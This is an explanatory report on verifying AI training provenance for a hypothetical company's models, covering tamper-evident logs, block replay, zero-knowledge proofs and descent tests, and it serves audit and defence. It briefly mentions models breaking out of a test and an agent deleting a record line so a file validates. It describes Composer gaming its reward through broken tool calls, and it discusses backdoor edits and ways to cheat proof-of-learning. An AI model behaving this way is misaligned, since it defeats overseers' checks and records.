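A log would be more useful if its entries came from something harder to influence than a Birch employee. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel that runs each stage of a model's development inside a trusted execution environment. At the end of each stage, the software signs a record containing the hashes of all inputs and outputs, along with details of the computing environment. The record also contains the hashes of the inputs' own records, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas stores the records in an append-only Merkle tree.

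Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model by current standards, and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in both cases. They describe these results as preliminary, and the overhead could be quite different for a model like B2. They also found that signed statements from GPUs, which do most of the computation in training a large model, were still difficult to support.

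Atlas protects against dishonest cloud providers, model-sharing sites and developers, but assumes that whoever runs the log is trustworthy. The design allows a model's vendor to run the log. If Birch ran it, that assumption would fail in the case an auditor cares about most, where Birch itself is dishonest, so somebody else should run the log or witness its roots.

### Finding what Birch left out

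An append-only log lets auditors detect when an entry has been removed, but not when Birch never wrote one. If Birch had trained B2 for an extra day on a file it did not want to disclose, it could have recorded nothing about that day.

**Sequence numbers** help auditors find missing records of runs that go through the normal pipeline. Birch's pipeline could assign each run a number and log it before training starts. If the log contains runs 311 and 313 but not 312, an auditor can ask what happened to it. If runs were numbered only when they finished, someone could discard a run with embarrassing results and leave no gap. The pipeline should also add an entry every hour, even if nothing has happened, because otherwise a quiet week looks the same as a week when recording was switched off. A run that an engineer starts by hand outside the pipeline gets no number, so its omission leaves no gap.

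Birch can make unrecorded work harder to use by having each server load weights only if they have a record. Besides checking the manifest, the serving code would look for B2's hash in the log and check the proof against a witnessed root. Birch then couldn't put a secretly trained model into service on these servers without logging something about it, though that entry could be false. The rule covers only the servers that enforce it, and an engineer who can change the serving code can remove it.

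**Outside records** are useful because Birch can't edit them. Suppose Birch does all its training on one rented cluster and uses it for nothing else. The three recorded runs took 57.5 hours in March, 17 hours in May and just over 129 hours from 28 May to 2 June, about 204 hours in total. If the cloud company billed Birch for 240 hours over the same months, about 36 hours are missing from the record, enough to train the reward model R1 twice. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed runs or idle time, but Birch should be able to give it. This comparison works best for large runs. A short fine-tune could easily go unnoticed among the idle hours, and a company that owns its computers has no rental bill to compare.

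An auditor can also compare the configurations in the PROV record with deployment logs kept by the systems that start servers and distribute requests. If the company that hosts the servers logged a restart at noon on 14 June but Birch recorded no deployment, the auditor should ask what the servers loaded.

If customers keep signed receipts for the assistant's replies, an auditor can check whether the reply for each receipt appears in Birch's log. If Birch had deleted 1% of replies at random, a random sample of 300 receipts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one for a missing reply. But if Birch had deleted only the harmful reply of 15:20, the sample would almost certainly miss it, and the auditor would need the receipt from the customer who received that reply.

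Birch could also give an incomplete answer from a complete log. Suppose an investigator asks which configuration was in force at 15:20, and Birch produces the entry for C17 with a valid proof but withholds the later entry for C18. Song and colleagues call this the completeness problem. With earlier tamper-evident loggers, an auditor could solve it only by fetching the whole log and repeating the analysis.

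Their system, vCause, proves that the answer is complete. It keeps a Merkle tree for each item, with the item's versions in time order, and each branching point in the tree includes the earliest and latest times below it. A proof that C17 was the latest version at or before 15:20 would fail, because C18 falls between C17 and 15:20. vCause also computes hashes that cover all the paths leading to and from each version, so nobody can drop an ancestor from the answer.

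In tests, vCause processed 25 million log entries in two minutes and produced a proof for an analysis of 100,000 nodes in 49 milliseconds. It added less than 1% to the workload of the monitored computers and 3.36% to that of the cloud service. It was designed for tracing attacks through programs and files on office computers, not for PROV, but both uses involve much the same questions. The main difference is that vCause assumes the monitored computers report honestly and treats only the cloud service that stores their logs as untrusted, whereas Birch controls both.

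### The first entry

No log can prove that its first entry about an event is true. If Birch recorded the wrong practice questions on 2 June and never changed the entry, every check of the signatures, roots and witnesses would still pass. An auditor needs separate evidence, for example from repeating part of the training and comparing the weights.

The table shows which faults each defence can expose.

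| Defence | Inconsistent | Altered later | Incomplete | False from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV's constraints | Many cases within one bundle | Only if the edit creates a contradiction | No | Only if the false entry contradicts another |
| Birch's signature | No | Edits by people without the key | No | No, but Birch can't easily deny having signed it |
| Hash chain held only by Birch | No | Careless edits | No | No |
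| Merkle tree with outside witnesses | No | Yes, once a witness has signed a root that covers the entry | Only entries that Birch removed | No |
| Sequence numbers | No | Some deletions | Runs that received a number | No |
| No loading without a record | No | No | Unrecorded weights in service | No |
| Bills, hosting logs and receipts | No | Sometimes | Large runs, deployments and replies with receipts | Sometimes, such as a false running time |
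| Trusted execution environment | No | Edits to the records it signed | No; work can take place outside it | Partly; it can show what code ran and on which files |

If Birch could adopt only one of these measures, it should probably send its roots to outside witnesses. This takes few resources and prevents Birch from changing its account after learning what an investigator is looking for. Birch would have to write any false entry before anyone knew which facts would matter, which makes lying much harder.

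### Secrecy and deletion

Birch can publish a root without revealing what is in the log, but hashes of individual entries can reveal their contents. Anyone who can guess an entry can hash the guess and compare. If an entry contains only the name of the person who approved a run, and Birch has 150 employees, an outsider needs at most 150 guesses. A proof about one entry also reveals the hash of the entry next to it, as the proof for entry 3 revealed h4.

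The usual remedy is to add a salt, a long random value, to each entry before hashing it. Nobody can test a guess without the salt, and Birch can give an auditor the salts for the relevant entries only. But if Birch salts the hashes of training documents, an author with an exact copy of a document needs Birch's help to find out whether Birch trained on it. Birch might prefer that for commercial reasons, so a regulator may want to decide whether these hashes should be salted.

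Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. But an append-only log is designed to make erasure obvious, so Birch should keep names, conversations and training documents outside the log and enter only their salted hashes. To erase a conversation, Birch deletes the text and the salt. The hash stays in the tree, so the proofs for all other entries still work.

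After the deletion, an auditor can prove that Birch logged something at that position and by that time, but not what it was. An unsalted hash of a name or email address would be riskier to keep, because anyone could guess the name or address and check it against the hash, and the hash probably still counts as personal data. Deleting a training document doesn't undo its effect on the weights, so the record should still show that B2's training used a document that Birch later erased.

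A company could use erasure requests as an excuse to destroy evidence. Birch should log each deletion as an activity that invalidates the deleted entity, with the time, the reason and the person responsible. If Birch erased forty conversations on 15 June after erasing only two in May, an auditor would want to see the requests.

### Who can write to the log

An engineer who made a mistake, the manager who approved it and an outside attacker covering their tracks all have a motive to change the record. AI agents with write access might change it too, because they can act in ways their operators didn't intend, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test in July 2026. An agent that maintains a training pipeline often has permission to edit the pipeline's record files.

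An AI agent could damage the record without trying to hide anything. Suppose Ines asks `ex:helper-7` to fix a PROV file that ProvValidator has rejected because it gives two times for B2's generation. The quickest fix is to delete one of the lines, which would make the file valid but remove the only sign that two people had disagreed about when Birch finished B2.

Birch should let AI agents and employees add entries but not change or delete them, and should run the log on separate machines with a signing key that the training pipeline can't reach. Whoever administers those machines could still rewrite the log, so it needs to send its roots to the witnesses automatically, without approval from anyone at Birch.

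## Testing whether a recorded run produced the weights

According to Birch's record, the run `ex:prefer` started from B1 and produced B2. Even with a witnessed log, an auditor has only Birch's word for this. The auditor can't reliably check it by repeating the run with the same inputs and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of B2, because in practice the hashes will almost never match, even if the record is accurate.

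### Why an exact repeat usually fails

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the final answer. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, does the same after adding the other 0.4, and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1000.8 to 1001.

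An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. A different type of chip or software version may also divide the work differently. Both can cause the tiny differences that build up during a training run and change the hash.

Engineers can prevent many rounding differences between runs by using the same chips and software and choosing "deterministic" operations, which always calculate in the same order. But some operations have no deterministic version on some chips, and auditors seldom have the same hardware as the company. A practical test therefore compares numbers approximately, over stretches of training short enough to keep the rounding differences small.

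Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights. Birch could support roughly this test for B2 if it had kept the checkpoints, optimiser states and batch log.

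Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that a trainer can cheat proof-of-learning by cherry-picking or manipulating the logs. Someone who already has the finished weights could invent a series of checkpoints leading up to them, with steps small enough to pass the check. Later researchers tried to remove the financial incentive to cheat. Another defence is to make the trainer hand over hashes during the run, before it knows which parts will be checked.

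### Checking a run in blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a system called AFTUNE. A language model is a stack of layers, each passing its output to the next. In every training step, the program runs some examples up through the layers, sends corrections called gradients back down, and adjusts the weights. AFTUNE divides the layers into groups of, say, four and the steps into groups of, say, eight. A block is one group of layers during one group of steps.

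The procedure has four stages.

1. Before training, the company and the verifier agree on the starting weights, dataset, settings and block size. The verifier receives hashes of the weights and the data.
2. During training, the company saves the numbers at the edges of each block. These are the outputs and gradients that pass between groups of layers, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each group of steps. It sends the verifier their hashes.
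3. After training, the verifier picks some blocks at random.
4. A trusted execution environment on the company's side loads each chosen block and checks the saved numbers against the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with what the company saved.

A block passes if the relative difference is no more than an agreed tolerance:

```
size of (recomputed − saved) / size of saved  ≤  tolerance
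```

The "size" of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The verifier learns only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret. Each block must fit in the environment's memory, which was 16 gigabytes in the tests. Training even a small image model entirely inside the environment took about 31 times as long as normal training.

An auditor can rely on hashes that Birch computed itself because each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs. If Birch saved a false number at an edge, the block that should have produced that number would fail when somebody repeated it. The chain of neighbours leads back to the starting weights and the training data. B1 is a good anchor because Birch logged its hash in March. The data are a weaker anchor because Birch chose `ex:questions-3` itself, whereas Jin and colleagues assume that a client supplies the dataset. A replay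 can show that Birch trained on the file with the recorded hash, but the auditor needs the file to find out what it contains.

The verifier must still trust the maker of the processor that provides the trusted execution environment. The verifier must also keep its choice of blocks secret until it has all the hashes. If checks begin during training, the company can see which blocks are checked and tamper with those that seem less likely to be checked.

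### What the recording costs

For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the training time and stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. Larger blocks take fewer resources to record, but checking each one takes about two minutes instead of 30 seconds. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, 2,048 examples in batches of 16 make 160 blocks. Checking them all in one trusted execution environment would take nearly three and a half hours, compared with just over two minutes for the run itself, although several environments could share the work.

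Birch's March fine-tune processed 40,000 examples three times each, for a total of 120,000. At the same rate, the saved numbers would fill 10 to 18 terabytes. B1 also has more than four times as many weights as the model in the test.

These figures are also for SGD, a simple optimiser. People more often fine-tune language models with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, switching to AdamW raised the extra training time from 21% to 33% and the storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes. Qwen3-14B did not fit on the test machine with AdamW.

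The tests covered ordinary fine-tuning on fixed examples, but in `ex:prefer`, B1 wrote replies to practice questions and the reward model R1 scored them. Birch would have to save every reply and score as training data, and an auditor would need a separate check that the models produced them. AFTUNE can also check a model's outputs, so this is probably feasible, but it would take extra storage and computation.

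### How many blocks to check

Suppose a run has *N* blocks, Birch has corrupted *k* of them, and the auditor checks *n*. The chance that the auditor misses every corrupted block is:

```
(N − k)/N  ×  (N − k − 1)/(N − 1)  ×  ...     (n factors)
```

With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them corrupted, and 10 checks, the probability that every check misses the corrupted blocks is 900/1000 × 899/999 × ... × 891/991, or about 0.35. The auditor therefore has about a 65% chance of catching Birch. If only one block is corrupted, the probability of missing it is 990/1000, and the chance of catching Birch falls to 1%. A 95% chance would take about 29 checks with 100 corrupted blocks and 950 with one.

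Widespread cheating is therefore easy to catch. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a company skipped half the training steps for Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 99.3% of the time. But if it altered a tenth of the weights at one moment, checking half the blocks would expose it only 50% of the time.

Small changes can still be serious. Researchers have published methods for editing a few layers directly to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or topic triggers. Jin and colleagues tried two of these methods on four layers, which lay in two blocks, and both blocks clearly failed when checked. But in a run of 256 blocks, an auditor who checked 26 at random would have about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two edited blocks.

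An auditor who suspects a particular kind of cheating can do better than random sampling. Poisoned training data, for example, enter through the lowest group of layers, so the auditor can check only that group's blocks. One published attack used 1,401 poisoned examples. In batches of 16, with four steps to a block, these would affect at least 22 of the group's blocks, and checking a tenth of the group's blocks would give about a 90% chance of finding an affected one.

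Jin and colleagues argue that even modest checking deters cheating, because a single detection permanently destroys trust. This argument is good for a company that hopes to keep its customers, but weaker for an intruder or an employee who expects to have left before the audit.

The check belongs in the lineage graph too. If Birch had recorded `ex:prefer` this way, a regulator could add these lines (the figures are invented).

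```
activity(audit:replay, 2026-07-06T09:00:00Z, 2026-07-06T15:00:00Z)
wasAssociatedWith(audit:replay, audit:regulator, audit:procedure-2)
used(audit:replay, ex:record-B2, -, [ prov:role="claim under test" ])
used(audit:replay, ex:trace-B2, -, [ prov:role="saved block edges" ])
wasGeneratedBy(audit:result-5, audit:replay, 2026-07-06T15:00:00Z)
entity(audit:result-5, [ ex:blocksInRun=1000, ex:blocksChecked=29,
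  ex:blocksFailed=0, ex:tolerance="0.001" ])
```

Birch's derivation line is unchanged, but it is now a tested link because somebody else has checked it and recorded how. The number of checks matters as much as the verdict, since passing 10 checks is much weaker evidence than passing 950.

### What the tolerance lets through

Birch trains on GPUs, and the trusted execution environment runs on an ordinary processor, so the two round numbers differently. The check needs some tolerance, or honestly recorded blocks would fail, but too much would let a company hide changes.

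Jin and colleagues found that an attacker who altered the weights to plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer had to make changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so a sensible tolerance would expose the attack. However, they tested one change at a time, and the published tests don't rule out an attack spread over many blocks. Each block starts from the saved weights, including any small error that has already passed, so an attacker could push the weights in the same direction in a thousand blocks, staying within the tolerance each time, and the changes could add up.

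The tolerance is a bigger problem when AFTUNE checks individual replies. Many services run their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with coarse rounding. In that format, the changes needed to alter a model's output were often no larger than the rounding differences, so an operator could manipulate a reply and still pass the check. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and Jin and colleagues recommend 32-bit as the minimum precision. They add that an operator would rarely have time to work out such a manipulation while a customer waits. For Qwen3-14B, recording made each request 7% to 15% slower and used 0.9 to 3.2 megabytes of storage per request. At that rate, a million replies a day would take Birch up to about 3 terabytes of storage.

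### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Birch could use one to prove that it trained an adapter on a particular file while keeping both secret, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust Birch's hardware.

Proofs of long calculations rely on random checks. Suppose Birch claims that one grid of numbers, C, is the product of two others, A and B. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and check whether C × *r* equals A × (B × *r*), which takes far fewer calculations than repeating the multiplication. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to numbers that Birch has committed to but never shows.

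Training also includes functions other than addition and multiplication. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) handle these in *zkLoRA* by proving that each result appears in a public table. They applied their system to open models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. LoRA represents the change to each grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. The width of the thin grids, called the rank, is often 8 or 16.

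Akgül and colleagues also use proofs to verify LoRA training. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the settings and the whole dataset, including each example's source and licence. For every step, the trainer then proves that the examples came from that dataset, that the program calculated the gradients correctly, and that the optimiser made the right adjustment. The system folds the proofs for all the steps into one.

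The trainer can also prove limits on the mix of data, for instance that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass were medical. Birch might want to prove this about a model that gave harmful medical advice. But the proof relies on dataset labels that Birch itself would have written.

With rank 8 and texts of 2,048 tokens, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove on a server with up to four large GPUs. With rank 16, it took 31.2 seconds. The finished proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under a fifth of a second. At the rank-8 speed, Birch would have needed just under nine hours to prove all 1,875 steps if it had trained an adapter in March in batches of 64.

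That estimate may be far too low for B1. Akgül and colleagues never name the base model or give its size. Jin and colleagues cite another zero-knowledge system that took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had computed a single token, with no training involved. Proving a whole training step in 17 seconds suggests that Akgül and colleagues used a much smaller model, and Birch shouldn't base a budget on the figure until somebody repeats the test on a named model.

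The company also has to plan for the proof before training, because provable training uses whole-number arithmetic and approximate versions of some functions. These changes made the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts unseen text, 2% to 3% worse. Birch could not produce such a proof afterwards for an ordinary run like `ex:prefer`, and B2 is a full fine-tune, not an adapter.

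### A cheaper proof that leaves out the training

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to avoid the computation needed to prove every step. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of a dataset, including a hash of its contents. The company fine-tunes a model on the data and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. It then proves, without revealing the weights, that it has a validly signed description, that it subtracted the weights correctly, and that it combined the difference with random numbers derived from its commitments to the signed description.

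None of these statements is about training. A company could obtain the signed dataset, train on different data, and subtract the old weights from the result. The subtraction would be correct and the signature valid, so the proof would pass. Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies that the dataset influenced the model, but their formal definition of cheating covers only proofs that contain a description the authority never signed. The system can therefore expose a false claim that a hospital approved a dataset, but not a false claim about which data the company used.

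The test used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. One table lists a proving time of 1.45 seconds for 32 layers, while another lists 122 seconds for the whole system. The same three timings also appear twice, once for 8, 16 and 32 layers and once for one, two and three datasets. The actual proving time is therefore unclear, though it is probably short because the proof covers so little of the work.

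### Limits on how far the weights moved

An auditor may not need to know every step of a run. Suppose Birch tells a regulator that it made only a small adjustment to B1. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, describe zero-knowledge proofs that the difference between two sets of weights stays within an agreed limit. Each company commits to its weights in advance, the verifier sets the limit, and nobody needs special hardware. The proofs cover three kinds of limit, each applied to one grid of weights at a time:

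- **Norm** is the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- **Rank** is the number of independent patterns in the change. A rank-8 adapter can produce a change of rank 8 at most.
- **Sparsity** is the number of weights that changed at all.

For the rank test, the prover commits to the thin matrices whose product should equal the change. The verifier converts the matrices and the change into polynomials, then compares the product with the change at one random point. A false claim would pass less than once in 2²⁴³ attempts. In 500 trials, the test rejected every change of rank 16 that the prover had described as rank 8. The sparsity test also rejected every false claim when the prover had altered 500 weights but reported only 100.

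Rounding makes the rank test hard to apply to finished models. If Birch merges an adapter into B2 and saves the result in 16 bits, rounding errors usually give the change a much higher rank than the adapter's. To use the test, Birch would have to commit to the weights before rounding them.

The norm test is less convincing. The prover adds up all the differences, giving each a random plus or minus sign, shows that the total is below a threshold, and repeats this 40 times. The threshold must be high enough for permitted changes to pass all 40 times, and by the published formula it is about 4.4 times the permitted norm. A change with 1.5 times the permitted norm would then fail at least once in only about 13% of cases. Shang and colleagues report catching 99.6% of such changes, which doesn't follow from the test as they describe it. By the same formula, a change would need about 2.4 times the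 permitted norm for the test to catch it 95% of the time. This matters for B2 because a full fine-tune is neither sparse nor low-rank, so the norm is the only useful limit.

The largest real model in the tests was GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. One processor core produced a 1.7-megabyte proof in 6.2 minutes, and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. If proving time rose in proportion to model size, a model of B2's size would take about 50 hours on one core, and many cores could share the work. The prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so a real system could be slower.

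A small change in the weights can still greatly change the model's behaviour. A model chooses each word by comparing scores. If "yes" scores 5.00 and "no" scores 4.99, a tiny adjustment can reverse the answer, and all the text that follows may differ. An attacker can look for the few weights that matter most, as the backdoor methods do when they edit four layers. The change in output has a mathematical bound, but that bound is the size of the weight change multiplied by a number that can be enormous for a deep network. Shang and colleagues accept that their proofs limit the weights and not the behaviour, and they recommend testing both.

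Large changes can also be harmless. If Birch reordered the units in one layer and made the matching change in the next, it would alter millions of weights without affecting the model's replies, apart from rounding differences.

### Evidence from the finished models

All these methods need Birch's cooperation, and most need it before training starts. An auditor who has only the finished models can still test whether one probably descends from another.

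An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting points end up far apart. If B2 is much closer to B1 than to other models of the same design, it almost certainly started from B1 or a closely related model. Reordering the units in one model could hide this similarity, so the auditor may need to match the units between the two models before subtracting.

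Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another using only the models' outputs. They send both models the same short random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and count how often the models continue with the same token. Even unrelated models agree some of the time, so they also compare the suspected descendant with several control models. They conclude that it descends from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

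For example, suppose B2 gives the same next token as B0 on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control model matches B2 on 410. Chance could explain a gap of a few dozen prompts, but not one of 210.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs they identified as parent and descendant were related, and they found 80% to 90% of all related pairs. These are good results for a test that needs no cooperation, but the share of wrong identifications, 5% to 10% in this study, could be much higher if an auditor compared B2 with thousands of possible parents, nearly all of them unrelated. B2 is also 15 times as large as the biggest model they tested.

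Heavy fine-tuning may remove the resemblance that the test measures, and unrelated models may agree because they were trained on similar data. Poorly chosen control models also make the comparison unreliable. The researchers assumed that a developer might hide a model's origin but wouldn't know how the test works. They warn that a developer who did know could disguise a model by adding noise to its outputs. An auditor should ask to test B2 by itself, because the system prompt and filters would affect Birch Assistant's replies.

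Agreement between two models is the same in both directions, so the test can't show which came first. It may also fail to distinguish a parent from a sibling. B2 might resemble K1, another company's fine-tune of B0, because they share an ancestor. Dated log entries can establish the order if both companies made them when the changes happened.

The test is most useful for finding a parent that Birch didn't declare. If Birch claimed to have trained B1 from scratch, a strong match with B0 would contradict the claim, and a regulator could then demand the training records. A model's outputs are much weaker evidence of what data it was trained on. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests based on outputs can't reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular example.

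### Which false statements each method would expose

The table covers the case where Birch had prepared for each method before training B2 and someone had extended the zero-knowledge proofs to full fine-tunes. Without that preparation, an investigator could only compare the finished models and repeat short stretches of training from whatever checkpoints Birch had kept.

| False statement about B2 | AFTUNE | Zero-knowledge proof of every step | ZKPROV | Proof of a limited change | Test of descent |
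|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Training started from B1" | Yes | Yes | No | Usually, if the real starting weights were unrelated to B1 | Often, if the real parent was unrelated to B1 |
| "Training used `ex:questions-3`" | Likely if Birch used other data in many steps | Yes | No | No | No |
| "An outside authority approved the data" | No | No | Yes, if the authority never signed them | No | No |
| "The run completed every step with the recorded settings" | Very likely if Birch skipped many steps | Yes | No | No | No |
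| "Nobody edited the weights by hand" | Only if the auditor checks an affected block, or if the edit came after the run | Yes | No | Only if the edit exceeds the limit | No |
| "No other model's weights went into B2" | Likely if the merge affected many blocks or came after the run | Yes | No | Only if the change exceeds the limit | Sometimes |
| "No other model wrote any of the training data" | No | No | No | No | Sometimes, if B2 came to resemble that model |

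## Recording models that change without separate events

An auditor can replay blocks of a training run because the run ended and left one finished set of weights, but some training doesn't end. Suppose that in September Birch launches Birch Live, a smaller assistant with 8 billion weights, and keeps training it on customers' reactions while they use it. Every ten seconds the training program completes an optimiser step, which changes nearly all the weights slightly, and sends the new weights to the servers.

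PROV is a poor fit for a model that changes continuously. A PROV entity has fixed aspects, and its generation is the instant when its production is complete, but Birch Live is never complete. W3C accepts that it is "challenging" to describe precisely where a changing thing came from, and gives the example of a daily weather report, whose source data differ from one day to the next. Birch can still describe its model correctly in PROV, but it has to decide which of the model's temporary states to record as entities, and PROV has no rule for choosing them.

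### Four conventions for naming the weights

At two bytes per weight, one copy of Birch Live takes 16 gigabytes. The figures below cover 90 days.

If Birch recorded an entity for every step, it would name 8,640 sets of weights a day, or 777,600 in all. It could then identify the exact weights that produced each reply. Storing every copy would take 12.4 petabytes, so in practice Birch would keep only the hashes, though even hashing 16 gigabytes every ten seconds is demanding.

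One option is to record every saved checkpoint as an entity. If Birch saves a copy every hour, it has 2,160 copies, which take up about 35 terabytes. Each hour of training is an activity that uses one checkpoint and that hour's feedback and generates the next checkpoint. A customer who asked something at 15:20 got a reply from weights somewhere between the 15:00 and 16:00 checkpoints, and the record has no entity for those weights.

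Birch can record the training as one 90-day activity with periodic snapshots, which generates the same 2,160 entities. This is arguably more accurate, since the training never stopped. But all the feedback enters the same activity, so the graph doesn't show which feedback came before which snapshot unless Birch puts a time on every `used` line.

Birch trains one copy of its model and serves another. Every few hours it freezes the training copy, hashes and tests it, and loads it onto the servers, so each reply comes from weights that have a name and a file. Customers get a model that is a few hours out of date, but few would notice.

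| Convention | Named versions in 90 days | Storage for all the copies | Weights behind a given reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity for every step | 777,600 | 12.4 petabytes | Identified exactly |
| Entity for every hourly checkpoint | 2,160 | 35 terabytes | Between two checkpoints 360 steps apart |
| One activity with hourly snapshots | 2,160 | 35 terabytes | Between two snapshots 360 steps apart |
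| Freezing every five hours | 432 | 6.9 terabytes | Identified exactly |

The hashes of all 2,160 hourly copies take only about 69 kilobytes. But nobody can run a model from its hash, so Birch has to keep the weights as well.

With an hourly checkpoint, the batch log and the optimiser state, an auditor could approximately recompute the steps that followed the checkpoint, as Jin and colleagues do for blocks of a run. If the optimiser keeps two four-byte running averages for each weight, saving its state increases each checkpoint from 16 to 80 gigabytes, and 90 days of hourly checkpoints take 173 terabytes.

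For a model that answers customers, freezing is the best of the four options. It needs the least storage, and it is the only one that lets an auditor identify and run the weights behind every reply. Saving checkpoints suits a model that nobody uses until training ends. A company that insists on updating live weights could keep hourly copies for a week and daily copies after that, and stop deleting them as soon as somebody reports an incident. Without an incident, the copies would take up about 4 terabytes over the 90 days.

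### How often deployed models really change

Birch Live is an extreme case and may not resemble any large language model now in service, but the Composer model from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, comes close. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the model on users' reactions. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

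Even Cursor's system, which the company calls "real-time", releases frozen weights in steps, several times a day. Cursor does this mainly for quality, since an untested update might be worse than the model it replaces, but separate releases are also what an auditor would want. Most familiar chatbots change their weights less often, in named releases. One company's account doesn't rule out continuous updating elsewhere, though such updating is easier to imagine in a small model that ranks adverts than in one that writes code.

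One product name can cover many versions. At one checkpoint every five hours, 432 sets of weights could carry the same name within 90 days. Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time, so the date alone might not identify the weights. Names can also mislead about descent. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* dates the release of Composer 2 to March 2026. Cursor started Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On that description the two are siblings, although the name Composer 2.5 suggests a revision of Composer 2.

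If Birch adopts the same method, each cycle is an ordinary training run.

```
activity(ex:cycle-212, 2026-10-20T05:00:00Z, 2026-10-20T10:00:00Z)
used(ex:cycle-212, ex:L211, -, [ prov:role="starting weights" ])
used(ex:cycle-212, ex:reactions-211, -, [ prov:role="customer feedback" ])
used(ex:cycle-212, ex:reward-rules-8, -, [ prov:role="reward rules" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:L212, ex:cycle-212, 2026-10-20T09:10:00Z)
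wasDerivedFrom(ex:L212, ex:L211)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:L212, ex:reactions-211)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:L212, ex:reward-rules-8)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:reactions-211, ex:L211)
```

The last line matters because the customers were reacting to replies from the previous version. Each version therefore derives from the one before it both directly and through customers' reactions, so a fault in the replies can reinforce itself from version to version.

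The record should include the reward rules because they can cause faults that no customer's message would explain. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail a task, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because the rules didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of replies that contained edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the rules. An investigator with only the conversations and the weights would find it hard to see why either habit had developed.

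### Derivation links have no size

Freezing solves the problem of names, but not the deeper problem that a trained model derives from all its data at once and PROV has no standard way to record how much each part contributed. This problem affects B1 as much as Birch Live. Birch has a hash for each document in the March fine-tune, so it could write tens of thousands of derivation lines from B1 to those documents. But each line would look the same whether B1 had learned dangerous advice from that document or almost nothing.

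Birch could attach a number to each line, as it did for the shares in a merged model. An engineer had chosen those shares, 60% and 40%, but somebody has to estimate the figure for a training document, which researchers call training-data attribution. The best-known method uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's output would have differed if the developer had left one example out of training. Retraining the model without that example would measure the difference directly, but doing this for every example would take too much computation.

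An influence function combines two gradients with the curvature. One gradient shows how the model's error on the reply would change as each weight moved, and the other shows the same for the training example. The formula divides by the curvature, which describes how quickly these gradients change as the weights move.

```
influence = (gradient for the reply)
            × (inverse of the curvature)
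            × (gradient for the example)
```

Suppose a model had only two weights. The gradient for the reply is (2, 1), for document A it is (1, 1), and for document B it is (1, −2). If we ignore curvature, we score each document by multiplying its gradient by the reply's gradient, weight by weight, and adding the products. A scores 3 and B scores 0, so B seems irrelevant. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the first product is divided by 4, and the scores become 1.5 for A and −1.5 for B. By this estimate, A made the reply more likely, and B made it less likely by the same amount.

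The formula's derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train language models that far, and that the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. Leaving out one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If a dataset contains 200 near-copies of the same bad advice, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

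### How accurate attribution is

The method can now be run on large models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a compressed version to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The stored gradients took about 1.4 terabytes, and scoring every example against 1,000 replies took 14 minutes. Computing the gradients requires a pass through all the training data, but an auditor can then reuse them for many questions.

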